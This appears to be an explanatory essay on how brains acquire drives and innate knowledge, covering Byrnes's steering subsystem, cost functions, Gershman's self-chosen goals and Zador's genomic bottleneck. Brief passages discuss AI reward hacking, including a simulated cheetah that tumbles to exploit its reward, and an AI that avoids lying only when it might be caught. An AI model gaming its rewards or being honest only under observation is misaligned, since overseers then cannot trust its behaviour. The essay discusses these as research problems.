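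The same obstacle arises for social standing. An adult's cortex contains neurons that become active when she thinks about popularity or debt. These neurons are in different places in different people, and a newborn doesn't have them at all, so a genome can't contain wiring instructions for them.

### The spider and the flinch

Byrnes proposes that the brain finds these neurons by learning. Adam Marblestone, a former neuroscience researcher at Google DeepMind, explained how this might work in a later interview with Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. Suppose something small and dark skitters towards a girl's arm. Inborn circuits in her steering subsystem detect the movement, and she flinches. Flinching is unpleasant, so she learns to avoid whatever led up to it. But the circuits respond only to small, dark, fast-moving things, so they can't react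 when somebody tells her there is a spider on her back.

Byrnes therefore adds a predictor, which he calls a Thought Assessor. It belongs to the learning subsystem and predicts only one signal from the steering subsystem, in this case the flinch. Its inputs come from the girl's learned model of the world. If some neurons tend to be active shortly before she flinches, their connections to the predictor grow stronger, and the connections weaken if the neurons are active and she doesn't flinch. This is supervised learning, with the steering subsystem supplying the labels.

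A toy predictor of the girl's flinches has two inputs. One is 1 when she has a spider in mind, the other is 1 when she is in the kitchen, and each is otherwise 0. The prediction is the sum of the weights on the active inputs, and both weights start at 0. After each event, the weight on every active input changes by half the prediction error, which is the outcome (1 for a flinch, 0 for no flinch) minus the prediction. The first spider appears in the kitchen, and she flinches. The prediction was 0, so both weights rise to 0.5. The next day she is in the kitchen without a spider in mind and doesn't flinch. The prediction was 0.5, so the kitchen weight drops to 0.25. If spider days and quiet days keep alternating, the spider weight approaches 1 and the kitchen weight approaches 0.

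At that point the word "spider" alone can produce a strong prediction, because hearing it activates the same input as seeing the animal. The prediction then goes back to the steering subsystem, which can set off the inborn reaction even though the girl hasn't seen anything move. Patel asked how this could work when she had no training example of a spider on her back. Marblestone answered that the predictor generalises because it has much richer inputs than the inborn circuit. In the girl's model of the world, spiders on the wall, in a book or in conversation have a lot in common.

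In Byrnes's model, the inborn circuits can override a prediction when their own sensory input gives better information, so false alarms can still correct the predictor. Without this override, a predictor that can cause a flinch would always make its own predictions come true.

### From reactions to goals

Marblestone applies the same idea to shame in an essay for the magazine Asterisk. He imagines making a mistake in front of a scientist whose work he admires. Nothing in his hypothalamus could represent a scientist or admiration. But the steering subsystem may have an inborn ability to detect crude cues of friendliness or status, perhaps from faces. A predictor trained on reactions to those cues would gradually respond to more abstract situations, until an error in a lecture could trigger shame.

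Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of these predictors. One of them estimates how good or bad a thought is overall, and goals arise from these estimates. The steering subsystem has no drive for getting out of debt, but through experience, a person's thoughts about debt can come to predict anxiety and embarrassment, and thoughts about paying it off, relief. A plan for repaying the debt can then be attractive before it has brought any reward, and she can spend years carrying it out.

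This account avoids the objection that ruled out Sutskever's idea. A predictor picks out neurons by what their activity predicts, so those neurons don't need to be in the same place in every brain.

It answers only part of his question, though. It explains how a crude reaction could spread to sophisticated concepts, but not exactly which crude reactions lie behind the wish for good standing, or what the hypothalamus has to detect to produce them. Byrnes has a more specific account of laughter than anyone has of the wish for respect. He proposes that circuits in the hypothalamus trigger laughter when there are mild signs of danger, such as tickling, and no signs of serious trouble. Marblestone reports that researchers have found such circuits in tickled rats. A predictor trained on that reaction could later respond to jokes and teasing, which involve a small social threat in a safe setting.

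### Many cost functions

Almost ten years earlier, Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) made a similar argument in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*. They proposed that the brain optimises cost functions, also called losses, and suggested that it has many of them, which differ between brain areas and change as a child develops. One area might reduce errors in movement while another reduces surprise at what the eyes see. An area that recognises faces might begin with a simple rule, such as looking for two dots above a line, and later learn to distinguish expressions with the help of error signals from areas involved in social reward.

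A general-purpose learner that looks for regularities in its experience will find the ones that are common or conspicuous, but some of those that matter most to a baby, such as where her mother is looking, are hard to notice. Marblestone and colleagues suggest that cost functions that take effect one after another could direct her learning towards these, with each stage preparing for the next. A duckling, for instance, first memorises what its parent looks like, then uses this memory to follow the parent while it learns to forage. They add that a genome may need far less information to specify a cost function than to specify the finished skill.

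Byrnes's predictors fit this hypothesis well, since each one is trained to reduce its own error. Machine learning systems usually have a few mathematically simple objectives, such as predicting the next word of a text. Marblestone told Patel his personal hunch was that the field has neglected more specific objectives, which may help explain how people learn so much from so little data.

Some findings from animals support the idea of many separate training signals. Marblestone's Asterisk essay describes fruit flies, which have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons that send signals to different compartments of their learning centre. It also describes young songbirds, which memorise an older bird's song and then practise it thousands of times. Their dopamine neurons signal whether a note came closer to the memorised song than expected or further from it, though the same circuits suppress these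 error signals when a bird sings to a potential mate. The reward therefore depends on a memory the bird acquired during its own life, which is the kind of link between innate drives and learned content that Byrnes needs. This doesn't show that the human brain makes the link the way he proposes.

### Learning to see hands

A computer model clearly demonstrates that a learner can acquire a sophisticated concept from a crude inborn cue. In *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts*, Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012) started from recognising hands and telling where someone is looking, two skills that babies learn early but that were very hard for computers at the time. Hands change shape constantly and often take up only a small part of the scene, and the signs of where a person is looking are subtle.

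The researchers gave their model a built-in detector for "mover" events, in which a moving part of the image touches a stationary part and makes it move or change. In everyday life, the mover is usually a hand. According to Ullman's lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, the training videos showed people moving about and handling objects. The model used the mover events it detected in these videos as examples of hands, without anyone labelling hands for it. From these examples it learned to recognise hands by their appearance and context, even in still pictures. According to the abstract of a talk on the model at the Technion, mover events were a more effective teaching signal than the alternatives the researchers tried.

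The model then used the same events to learn about gaze. People generally look at an object as they reach for it, so the point of contact indicates where they are looking. According to the Weizmann Institute's *From Innate Biases to Complex Visual Concepts*, the model extracted an image of the person's face at the start of each mover event and learned to associate it with the direction from the face to the point of contact. It found the face with a ready-made face detector, because the researchers assumed that babies can already detect faces when they begin to learn about gaze. The test used 700 images of eight people, according to slides for CBMM, a research centre at MIT, and the model was always tested on somebody it had not been trained on. Its accuracy approached that of adults who saw the images under similar conditions, although it relied mainly on the direction of the head.

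The model shows that a simple cue is enough, but not that babies use it. *Infants Learn to Follow Gaze in Stages* provides one piece of supporting evidence. It tested a prediction from work with a robot and found that babies' accuracy differed between horizontal and vertical shifts of gaze. Theories in which babies follow a gaze because they understand that the other person wants to share something with them do not predict this difference. The assumption about faces is less secure. From very early on, babies prefer face-like patterns of dots to the same patterns upside down, but as *Free viewing biases for complex scenes in preschoolers and adults* notes, researchers still disagree about whether the preference is innate, and some have criticised the methods of a study that reported it before birth.

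The model by Ullman and colleagues also has no motivations. It shows how a concept can develop from a crude cue, but Byrnes must then explain how that concept comes to motivate behavior.

### Counting cell types

More recent evidence comes from maps of the mouse brain that classify neurons by the genes active in them. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, compares the number of neurons in each region with the number of distinct cell types there. The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but deeper structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety of types.

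Chen and Macosko describe the relationship as a power law, in which the number of types grows in proportion to $N^a$, where $N$ is the number of neurons. They report that the exponent $a$ is below 1 in the learning subsystem and above 1 in the steering subsystem. For example, a region with ten times as many neurons would have about three times as many types if $a$ were 0.5, and about 16 times as many if $a$ were 1.2.

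Byrnes divides the brain into a learning system and a system of inborn rules. A learning system can grow by adding copies of the same unit, just as engineers enlarge a neural network by adding parameters. The human cortex is twice the size it would be in a chimpanzee, and evolution achieved this mostly by making more of the same cells. A system of inborn rules can't grow this way, because each new rule needs its own circuit.

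The pattern fits the theory, but it could fit other theories too. The brainstem also controls breathing and swallowing, and swallowing alone requires precisely timed contractions of dozens of muscles. Some or even most of the variety could come from controlling the body and have little to do with rewards. The preprint is also not an independent test, because Chen and Macosko credit Byrnes with inspiring the concept of the two subsystems and thank him for help with the writing.

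Researchers have stimulated specific groups of cells in rodents and produced thirst, itching, nausea and a state resembling loneliness. In a few human patients, electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus has caused despair, shame or extreme generosity. If activity in the hypothalamus can produce shame, the steering subsystem plausibly contains the social reactions that Byrnes's account requires. These cases don't show what normally triggers the reactions, which is the part Sutskever found mysterious.

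Marblestone admires the theory but calls it very speculative. He writes in Asterisk that Byrnes has not fully worked out the biology or the algorithms, and that testing the details without a better map of the brain would be a somewhat undirected search. He thinks doing better would take large mapping projects and several years.

### Byrnes's call for reward function design

Byrnes studies the brain because he wants to know what drives to give an AI. He argues in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) that researchers have put almost all their effort into how a system learns from rewards and very little into what the rewards should be. A 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning, he says, typically has only a few paragraphs on that subject. Yet a tiny change to the rewards can have an enormous effect. A program that gets +1 for winning a board game and −1 for losing will learn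 to win, but swapping the two numbers will make it learn to lose.

A reward can depend only on what somebody or something detects, so choosing better reward values isn't enough. Byrnes compares a penalty for lying with the more dangerous-sounding penalty for getting caught lying. In practice they are the same, because either one applies only when someone notices the lie. Human drives have this weakness too, but they still lead many people to be honest when nobody is watching, and Byrnes would like to know how.

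He doesn't expect an intelligent machine to develop such drives automatically. Some people with very unusual social instincts are highly capable, and he says he has known sociopaths who understood ethics well but didn't care about it. This evidence is anecdotal, but it illustrates a sound distinction between understanding a value and being motivated by it. An AI designed for capability alone might understand ethics without caring about it.

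Byrnes has in mind general-purpose reinforcement learners that resemble brains more than current language models do, and he expects that researchers will eventually build them. Marblestone points out that if language models prove sufficient, Byrnes's picture of the brain will be much less useful for AI safety.

A commenter on Byrnes's essay asked why he believes that the brain is a reinforcement learner. Byrnes conceded that this is controversial and said it depends on the definition. In his view, the brain doesn't use the particular reinforcement learning algorithms that machine learning researchers now use, but it does make actions with good consequences more frequent. Psychologists used the term in this broader sense long before computers could learn. The broad definition makes his claim easier to defend but less informative, because many different mechanisms could have that effect. The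 spider example doesn't depend heavily on whether the brain is a reinforcement learner, since its predictor learns from labels and not from rewards, but the account of how people come to choose one plan over another depends on it much more.

Other readers objected to Byrnes's comparison between human drivers and self-driving cars. He wrote that a person can learn to drive in about a week with minimal instruction, whereas teaching a machine took dozens of experts, 15 years and $5 billion. But a learner driver has already had well over a decade of seeing, moving and watching other people drive, and she uses roads that engineers have adapted to human eyes and reflexes over a century, after tens of millions of deaths. One reader noted that nobody would blame the brain's reward function if an immigrant who speaks no English couldn't pass the British theory test without first learning English or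 Welsh.

This is a good objection to Marblestone's hunch that specific cost functions explain much of human learning speed. Culture, experience and inherited abilities also contribute, and nobody has measured how much they leave for cost functions to explain. The objection matters less for Byrnes's answer to Sutskever, which is about what people come to want, not how fast they learn. A child can learn from her culture which achievements bring respect, but this won't motivate her unless she cares about respect.

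### Goals that people invent

Drives also leave much about a person's particular goals unexplained. In 2014, Bruce Masters set the record for the most pubs visited, with 46,495. A drive for status might explain why he wanted to hold a record, but not why he chose that one. Gershman (2025) uses this example in *Subjective functions* to argue that people create new objectives, in addition to those they have been given, and pursue them with determination.

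To model this, Gershman changes the standard setup of reinforcement learning. The agent chooses a goal $g$, a state to reach, and receives a reward of 1 in that state and 0 in every other, so it chooses its own reward function. To compare goals, it needs a higher-level objective, which Gershman calls a subjective function because it depends on the agent's own condition.

Expected reward would be a poor choice of subjective function. An agent that always chose the goal with the highest expected reward would pick the nearest easy one over and over again. Gershman proposes that agents should instead look for goals that will turn out better than they expect. The starting point is the prediction error, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

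$$\delta_t = R_g(s_t) + \gamma \hat{V}_g(s_{t+1}) - \hat{V}_g(s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at time $t$, $R_g(s_t)$ is the reward there, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. $\hat{V}_g(s)$ is the agent's estimate of how much discounted reward it will collect from state $s$ onwards if it pursues $g$. The error is positive when a step goes better than the agent had estimated. Expected prediction error, $U_g$, is the average discounted sum of all these errors from the starting state $s_0$:

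$$U_g(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \delta_t\right]$$

Most of this sum cancels out. The first error, $\delta_0$, includes $+\gamma\hat{V}_g(s_1)$, while the second, once discounted, includes $-\gamma\hat{V}_g(s_1)$. The same happens at every later step, so after $T$ steps the total is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \delta_t = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t R_g(s_t) + \gamma^T \hat{V}_g(s_T) - \hat{V}_g(s_0)$$

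As $T$ grows, $\gamma^T$ shrinks towards zero and the middle term disappears, provided that the estimates don't grow without limit. The average of the discounted rewards is by definition the true value, $V_g(s_0)$. This leaves

$$U_g(s_0) = V_g(s_0) - \hat{V}_g(s_0)$$

The attraction of a goal is thus its true value minus its estimated value, where the true value is the average reward the agent would collect if it kept acting as it does now. The derivation assumes that the estimate stays fixed, or changes only slowly, while the errors add up.

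Suppose a girl wants to cross a stream on stepping stones. She doubts she can do it and estimates the value of trying at 0.3, but she is better at it than she thinks, and the true value is 0.8. The table compares this goal with others she might consider.

| Goal | True value | Her estimate | Attraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing on the stones, before she has tried | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Crossing on the stones, once she knows how well she does | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
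| Clearing the stream in one jump, which she knows is impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Climbing a tree that is harder than it looks | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.5 |

She isn't attracted to goals she has mastered or goals she knows are hopeless, so she moves on to things she can learn. The proposal has a similar effect to the novelty reward that helped the simulated bird find its worms, but the attraction disappears when the estimate is right, not just when a place has become familiar.

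People continue to enjoy some things that hold no surprises, which the formula alone doesn't account for. Gershman therefore also considers a mixture, $\alpha V_g + (1-\alpha)U_g$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If $\alpha$ is 0.2, the attraction of the stepping stones is 0.56 at first and falls to 0.16 after the girl has learned how well she does.

An agent that sets its own rewards might make every state rewarding and do nothing. Expected prediction error discourages this form of reward hacking because the agent would soon learn to expect the reward, and an expected reward produces no error. The agent could keep its errors large by learning more slowly, but it would then collect less reward, which counts against it as long as $\alpha$ is above zero.

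### Pencils and stickers

Gershman draws on several experiments, all by other researchers. The most vivid are by Chu and Schulz (2023), who worked with four- and five-year-olds. They fixed pencils to a wall, some within easy reach and others high enough that a child had to jump for them. When the researchers asked the children to fetch a pencil, most took a low one. When they suggested playing a game to get the pencil, the children tended to jump for a high one.

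In another experiment, Chu and Schulz put a box of stickers at the end of a spiral made of tape and coloured dots. All the children told to fetch the stickers walked straight to the box, but most of those invited to play followed the spiral.

The children had changed the goal and then pursued the new one competently, so they were not simply being inefficient. Jumping is a sensible way to reach a high pencil, and following the line is a sensible way to complete a spiral. Gershman suggests that they chose goals with less predictable outcomes, from which they could learn how well they jump or keep to a line.

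That is plausible, but the experiments don't favor his formula over other explanations. The children may enjoy jumping, or they may have taken the word "game" as a hint that the adults wanted something more interesting than the shortest route. To test expected prediction error, researchers would need to measure how well each child thought she could jump and how well she actually could, and check whether the difference predicted her choice. Gershman also cites studies in which adults and four-year-olds preferred tasks at which they were improving. These studies come closer to testing the formula, but several older theories of curiosity make the same prediction.

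Gershman finds further support in research on happiness and information. In a gambling task, people's moment-to-moment happiness depended strongly on whether their recent results had been better or worse than expected. People at risk of Huntington's disease often avoid genetic testing and tend to underestimate their risk. The formula accounts for this, because someone who is too optimistic can expect only bad surprises from a test. Pigeons, however, will accept half as much food in exchange for a light that signals whether food is coming. Gershman proposes that they underestimate the value of the food, and he gives a reason why a delay before it arrives might cause this. The formula can fit both cases, but only by assuming that the people are too optimistic and the pigeons too pessimistic. Unless someone measures these estimates separately, it will be hard to find a result that contradicts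 the formula.

A more basic difficulty is that the agent doesn't know the true value. If the girl knew it was 0.8, she would already have corrected her estimate, and the goal would no longer attract her. She needs some indirect sign that a goal will turn out better than she expects, such as past success with similar ones. Gershman says an agent must learn to anticipate its own prediction errors, but he doesn't claim to have a finished algorithm. He leaves open how well the method would work with a very large number of possible goals, and whether it can predict the goals that particular people choose.

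The formula also ranks goals but doesn't explain where they come from. A goal such as visiting every pub has zero attraction until somebody thinks of it. Most of Gershman's analysis deals with goals that are single states, such as standing on the far bank of a stream. He says the framework extends to rewards based on several features at once, but it isn't obvious which features would define being a good friend.

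An agent that chooses its own goals still has an objective that came from elsewhere. Gershman notes that any agent of this type is mathematically equivalent to an ordinary reinforcement learner with more states. An engineer who built one would not have to list its goals, but would still have to write the rule for selecting them. If people follow such a rule, it presumably evolved, as thirst did.

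## What animals know before they learn

Thirst gives an animal a reason to look for water, but the animal also needs to be able to walk and to tell a puddle from a shadow. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and newborn spiders are ready to hunt. They have had almost no time to learn, so they must inherit much of what they can do. Researchers disagree about how much animals inherit and in what form.

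The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning. Many machine learning researchers at the time hoped to find the learning method that lets children manage with so few labelled examples. One network that answered questions about pictures needed more than ten million question-answer pairs. A child who asked a question every second, day and night, would take about four months to hear that many answers. Zador accepts that a better method might use the large amount of unlabelled input children also receive, but he doubts that even the cleverest method could work fast enough to explain how colts walk within hours of birth.

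### Forms of innate knowledge

The simplest innate knowledge is a reflex, such as a mouse's flight from an expanding dark shape. Some inherited behaviour is much more elaborate. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ in length and complexity. Pups raised by a mother of another species grow up to dig burrows like those of their biological parents, so they can't have learned the design from her.

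Animals also inherit wiring that prepares them to learn. Rats have "place cells" in the hippocampus, each active when the rat is in a particular spot. These cells form a map the first time pups explore an open area outside the nest, which suggests that the tendency to make maps is innate. The maps themselves are learned, and the cells form a new one whenever the rat enters a new environment.

An innate tendency to attend to certain things can be just as useful as innate knowledge. Newly hatched chicks and ducklings become attached to the first conspicuous object they see, which is normally their mother, so their genes don't need to contain a picture of her. Similarly, Ullman and colleagues built a detector for "mover" events into their model of infant vision, which pointed the model to examples of hands.

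The most ambitious proposal is that babies start with expectations about how the world works. The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke holds that infants have a few systems of core knowledge from the start, which cover objects, agents, number and space. On this view, babies expect objects to hold together, to move along continuous paths and to affect one another only on contact. They also expect agents to pursue goals, can tell apart two collections that differ greatly in number, and use the shape of their surroundings to work out where they are. Much of the evidence comes from measuring how long babies look at things, because they tend to look longer at events that surprise them, such as a ball that seems to pass through a solid wall.

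But many of the babies in these experiments were several months old and had already spent hundreds of hours looking at objects. They may have been born expecting that a ball can't pass through a wall, or they may have learned this quickly. Researchers can't tell which from looking times alone.

Researchers also dispute whether monkeys and human babies have an innate preference for faces. Zador cites monkeys that were raised without seeing faces and still preferred them when they first saw some. But a 2017 experiment by Arcaro and colleagues found that monkeys need to see faces for the specialised face areas of their brains to form.

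### Why animals inherit some knowledge and learn the rest

Zador compares two imaginary species. Members of the first perform at 98% of their adult level from birth. Members of the second start at 50% and need a month of learning to catch up. If both end up equally capable, the first species should outcompete the second, because more of its young survive the first month.

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, give a simple formula for this advantage:

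$$p(t+1) = p(t)\,\big[1-\alpha\,(1-c(t))\big]$$

Here $p(t)$ is the probability that the animal is still alive at time $t$, and $c(t)$ is the share of its responses that are correct. The constant $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how dangerous mistakes are. Suppose each step is a day and $\alpha$ is 0.1. An animal that gets 98% of its responses right from the start has a 94% chance of surviving 30 days. One that improves steadily from 50% to 98% over those 30 days has only about a 45% chance.

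But if the world changes within a lifetime, inherited behaviour may never be as good as learned behaviour. A fruit-eating animal could evolve a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit grows. The formula also leaves out parents, who can protect a helpless infant from its mistakes. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that the formula does not explain why young mammals are helpless for so long.

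### The storage problem

Innate knowledge has to fit into the genome. The human genome has about three billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to record, so the genome holds about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes.

The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections through which neurons send signals to one another. A complete wiring list would have to name the target neuron of each synapse. Naming one neuron out of nearly 100 billion takes about 36 bits, because each additional bit doubles the number of neurons that a label can distinguish. The list would therefore exceed the capacity of the genome by a factor of

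$$\frac{10^{14}\times 36}{6\times 10^{9}} = 600{,}000$$

Zador uses 37 bits and puts the shortfall at a factor of at least a million, which rounds it up somewhat. Even without the rounding, the genome would be far too small to hold the list if every base pair described the brain, and the list leaves out the strengths of the connections.

The genome of the roundworm *C. elegans* is large enough to list every connection in its nervous system. The worm has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. A table with one bit for every possible pair of neurons would take about 91,000 bits, and the genome can hold about 200 million. Worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring. The human genome is too small to list the brain's connections, so it has to contain rules for building the brain instead.

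Rules can be very compact. "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size. Growing neurons can find their targets by chemical markers on the surfaces of other cells, and a genome can build thousands of copies of a small circuit from one description. A rule may even describe a method of learning. Zador's example is the instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game. The instruction is short, but the resulting network is very complex.

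The genome is too small to encode an arbitrary wiring diagram, but this doesn't show that animals know little at birth. A brain with regular wiring needs far less than 36 bits per synapse, and 750 megabytes can hold a great many rules. It is less clear whether compact rules can contain specific knowledge. A circuit repeated across the cortex might help an animal see edges, but copying it would not enable a spider to build a web.

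Zador calls the limited capacity of the genome the "genomic bottleneck" and suggests that it is an advantage. Because the genome can't encode every detail of a successful brain, it has to encode general patterns, which are more likely to work in new situations. In machine learning terms, the bottleneck acts as regularisation. As evidence that the limit may be useful, Zador points out that genomes can be much larger than ours, and the marbled lungfish's is more than 40 times as large. This is weak evidence, since even a genome 40 times the size of ours would be about 15,000 times too small to list every connection in a human brain.

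### Compressing a network into a genome

Shuvaev and colleagues, including Zador, tested the idea with two artificial neural networks. The larger one represents the brain and performs a task such as recognising handwritten digits. The smaller one represents the genome. Every neuron in the large network has a label made of ones and zeros, which represent the presence or absence of molecular tags. The small network takes the labels of two neurons as input and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair of neurons sets all the connections in the large network.

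Training alternates between the two. The large network practises the task for a while, and the small network then learns to reproduce the resulting connection strengths as well as it can. Because it has too few parameters to memorise them all, it has to find patterns. It then builds a new large network, which practises in turn. For the digits, the researchers repeated this cycle 500 times. The aim was a large network that performs well as soon as it is built:

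$$J = E_0(G) + \gamma H(G)$$

$G$ is the small network, $E_0(G)$ is the error of the large network before any training of its own, and $H(G)$ is the amount of information in $G$. The constant $\gamma$ sets the penalty for a larger genome. In practice, the researchers fixed the size of the small network and then minimized the error.

| Task | Compression | Accuracy before learning | Accuracy of a fully trained network |
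|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

An untrained network with random connections would score about 10% on either task. A small network with 1,973 parameters was enough to build one with 636,010, a 322-fold compression. When the researchers shuffled the larger network's connection strengths, its accuracy fell to chance, so the small network had captured the arrangement of the connections as well as the right mixture of strong and weak ones.

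The method also worked for video games. In BeamRider, a network compressed about 3,500-fold played almost as well in its first games as a fully trained one. The researchers also trained a simulated cheetah to run forward as fast as possible. Without compression, it often learned to tumble on its head or slide on its back, which is a form of reward hacking. Networks compressed 4.9-fold ran normally from the first attempt. They also adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by half, since the tumbling cheetahs first had to unlearn that way of moving.

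Zador's idea that a bottleneck preserves general patterns received mixed support. A genome trained on digits slightly slowed the network's learning when the new task was to recognise clothes. A genome trained on photographs sped up learning to read house numbers as much as copying the whole trained network did, although it had 92 times fewer parameters. The benefit came from the early layers, which respond to simple visual features. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random connections.

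These experiments show that a small set of rules can contain specific knowledge, but not that real genomes do. The compression is far below the factor of 600,000 for the human brain, although Shuvaev and colleagues argue that their method should scale well because labels need few extra tags as the network grows. Ten tags can distinguish about a thousand neurons, and 20 about a million. Nobody has tested whether a network the size of a brain would still work after that much compression. The cycle also writes what the large network has learned back into its genome, which animals can't do. The researchers call this biologically unrealistic, but argue that natural selection could have a similar overall effect.

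### A better start or faster learning

The compressed photograph networks started at 76% and then improved at the same rate as an ordinary network that had reached 76% through training. Innate knowledge and fast learning are therefore separate advantages, although both allow an animal to master a task early.

Midler and Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, reported the opposite combination. They evolved the initial connection strengths of networks over thousands of generations. In each generation, every network trained briefly on a task, and the ones that performed best afterwards became parents. The offspring inherited the strengths their parents had *before* training, with small random changes, so nothing a parent learned could pass directly to its offspring, unlike in the bottleneck experiments.

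One task was to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 1,000 time steps. After 2,000 generations, the evolved networks kept the pole up for about 5 steps without further training, no better than untrained networks, which managed about 7. Still, their choices of left or right agreed with those of successful networks more often than they would have by chance.

The second task was to learn facts about a set of items, for instance that a canary can fly. The evolved networks again showed no improvement before training. But an unevolved network needed an average of 1,597 passes through the data to reach the required accuracy, while one evolved for 4,000 generations needed 148.

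eLife published the study, Midler and Vazquez (2026), in August 2026 together with its reviews. The editors judged the investigation useful but the evidence incomplete. One reviewer wanted a comparison with networks that train for a few steps, receive random changes and train again, without selection, because otherwise it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from evolution. The same reviewer found it implausible that offspring would inherit every connection strength, and the storage arithmetic rules this out for large brains. The other reviewer thought the method was probably a rediscovery of an existing one, and noted that researchers had combined evolution and learning without passing on learned connection strengths as early as the 1980s.

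That reviewer also suggested that evolution may have pushed the networks' internal representations of all the items far apart, which would make it easy for training to attach the right facts to each one. Before training, such a network would contain no facts about canaries, but it could learn them easily. Midler and Vazquez measured learning speed only on the task for which the networks had evolved, so their results can't show whether the networks had become better at learning in general.

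### Raising chicks with a single object

Researchers can control what a newborn animal sees, although they can't reset the connections in its brain and start again. *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) explains that chicks suit this purpose because they can walk on their first day, don't need parental care, and can go into a controlled environment as soon as they hatch.

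In an experiment published in 2013, the psychologist Justin Wood moved newly hatched chicks in darkness to a chamber with displays on two walls. For their first week, the only object they saw was a virtual one, which turned back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, he showed this object on one wall and an unfamiliar one on the other, and measured which the chicks spent more time near. When the familiar object appeared from the usual angle, the chicks chose it in 79% of trials. They still chose it in 69% of trials when it appeared from new angles, some of which made it look very different, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

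The chicks may have hatched knowing how objects look from different sides. Lee, Gujarathi and Wood (2021), in *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, tested whether a neural network could learn this from the same experience. They built a virtual copy of the chamber, moved a simulated camera around in it at random, and collected 10,000 images of a single object turning through a single range of angles. They then trained networks on these images without labels. In the most successful methods, the network learned to give similar internal descriptions to two altered versions of the same image.

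To test the networks, the researchers added a final layer and trained it to tell the two objects apart. When this layer had examples from ten of the twelve ranges of angles, all the methods did at least as well as the chicks. With examples from only one or two ranges, the best methods still did about as well as the chicks. Lee and colleagues conclude that such networks may not need more data than newborn animals.

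They also point out that a chick sees far more than people assume. If its brain takes in one image every tenth of a second, it receives 36,000 images in its first hour and about 6 million in a week without sleep. The networks were trained on only 10,000 different images, but each was shown 500 times, for a total of 5 million presentations.

The networks had an important advantage in the comparison, because their final layer was trained on labelled examples of both objects, at least 1,000 images of each, whereas the chicks had no labels and had never seen the second object before the tests. The networks' designers also built in two inductive biases. The architecture applied the same visual filters across the whole image, and the training method treated an image as the same after cropping, flipping or changing its colours. The experiment therefore shows that a learner can match the chicks without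 innate knowledge of particular objects, but it doesn't show that a learner can succeed without any useful biases.

Chicks also choose where to look, while the networks learned from images taken by a randomly moving camera. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) proposes a closer comparison, in which artificial agents move through the same environments as the chicks and face the same tests. Researchers can then compare how strongly the chicks and agents become attached to the first object they see and how well they recognise it.

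### The case for blind fitting

A childhood in the ordinary world provides vastly more images than the millions available during a week in a bare chamber. Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, build a general theory on this observation. They argue that brains and artificial networks both learn by adjusting an enormous number of connections to fit an enormous number of examples, without having to discover the underlying rules. Evolution, they say, is also a blind fitting process, since it adapts fish to water without understanding how fluids flow.

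They distinguish mainly between interpolation, handling new cases that lie among familiar ones, and extrapolation, handling cases beyond them. They trained a network with about 180,600 parameters on points from a wave-shaped curve, at positions between −5 and 5. It predicted new points within that range almost perfectly but failed outside it, because it hadn't learned the formula for the wave. They then trained the network on positions from −15 to 15, where the curve followed no simple formula, and it again predicted new points well. With enough varied experience, a learner rarely has to go beyond what it has seen, so it matters less that it can't extrapolate.

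Hasson and colleagues suggest that people don't need an innate template of a face, only a great deal of experience with the faces around them. A network trained on 200 million pictures of 8 million people could recognise faces it had never seen before. A typical person recognises about 5,000 faces, and they predict that a network trained on only that many people would perform more like a human.

Hasson and colleagues agree with Zador that no brain is a blank slate. Evolution shapes the body, the senses and the layout of neural circuits, and it fixes some circuits, such as those in the retina, almost completely. They disagree with Spelke's view that children are born with specific knowledge, such as that hidden objects continue to exist. They think building this in would be inefficient if a child can extract it from experience.

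Whether learning an ability is inefficient depends on how long the animal can wait for it. A human baby is protected for years and has time to learn about hidden objects. A colt that had to learn to walk over several months would probably not survive. Hasson and colleagues focus mainly on human abilities, while most of Zador's examples come from other animals, so both could be largely right.

The comparison with evolution isn't evidence against core knowledge either. If evolution is a blind fitting process, it could have fitted a baby's expectations to the behaviour of objects over millions of generations. To show that these expectations are learned, Hasson and colleagues have to rely on their other claim, that a single childhood provides enough data. The chick experiment supports this claim for recognising an object from new angles, but not for burrow design in deer mice.

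### Do evolution and training search in the same way?

The philosopher Lotem Elber-Dorozko argues in *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience* that the comparison exaggerates the similarity between how brains and artificial networks came to be the way they are. Engineers usually train a network for one task, whereas evolution and learning shape a brain under many demands at once, within limits set by physical structure and development.

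Many abilities are by-products. People can play chess, but their brains didn't evolve for it, so a program designed only for chess is unlikely to work the way a human player does. Elber-Dorozko imagines a scientist who notices that a light bulb gives off heat and tries to explain this by building a radiator. The radiator produces just as much heat, but studying it reveals little about how the bulb works.

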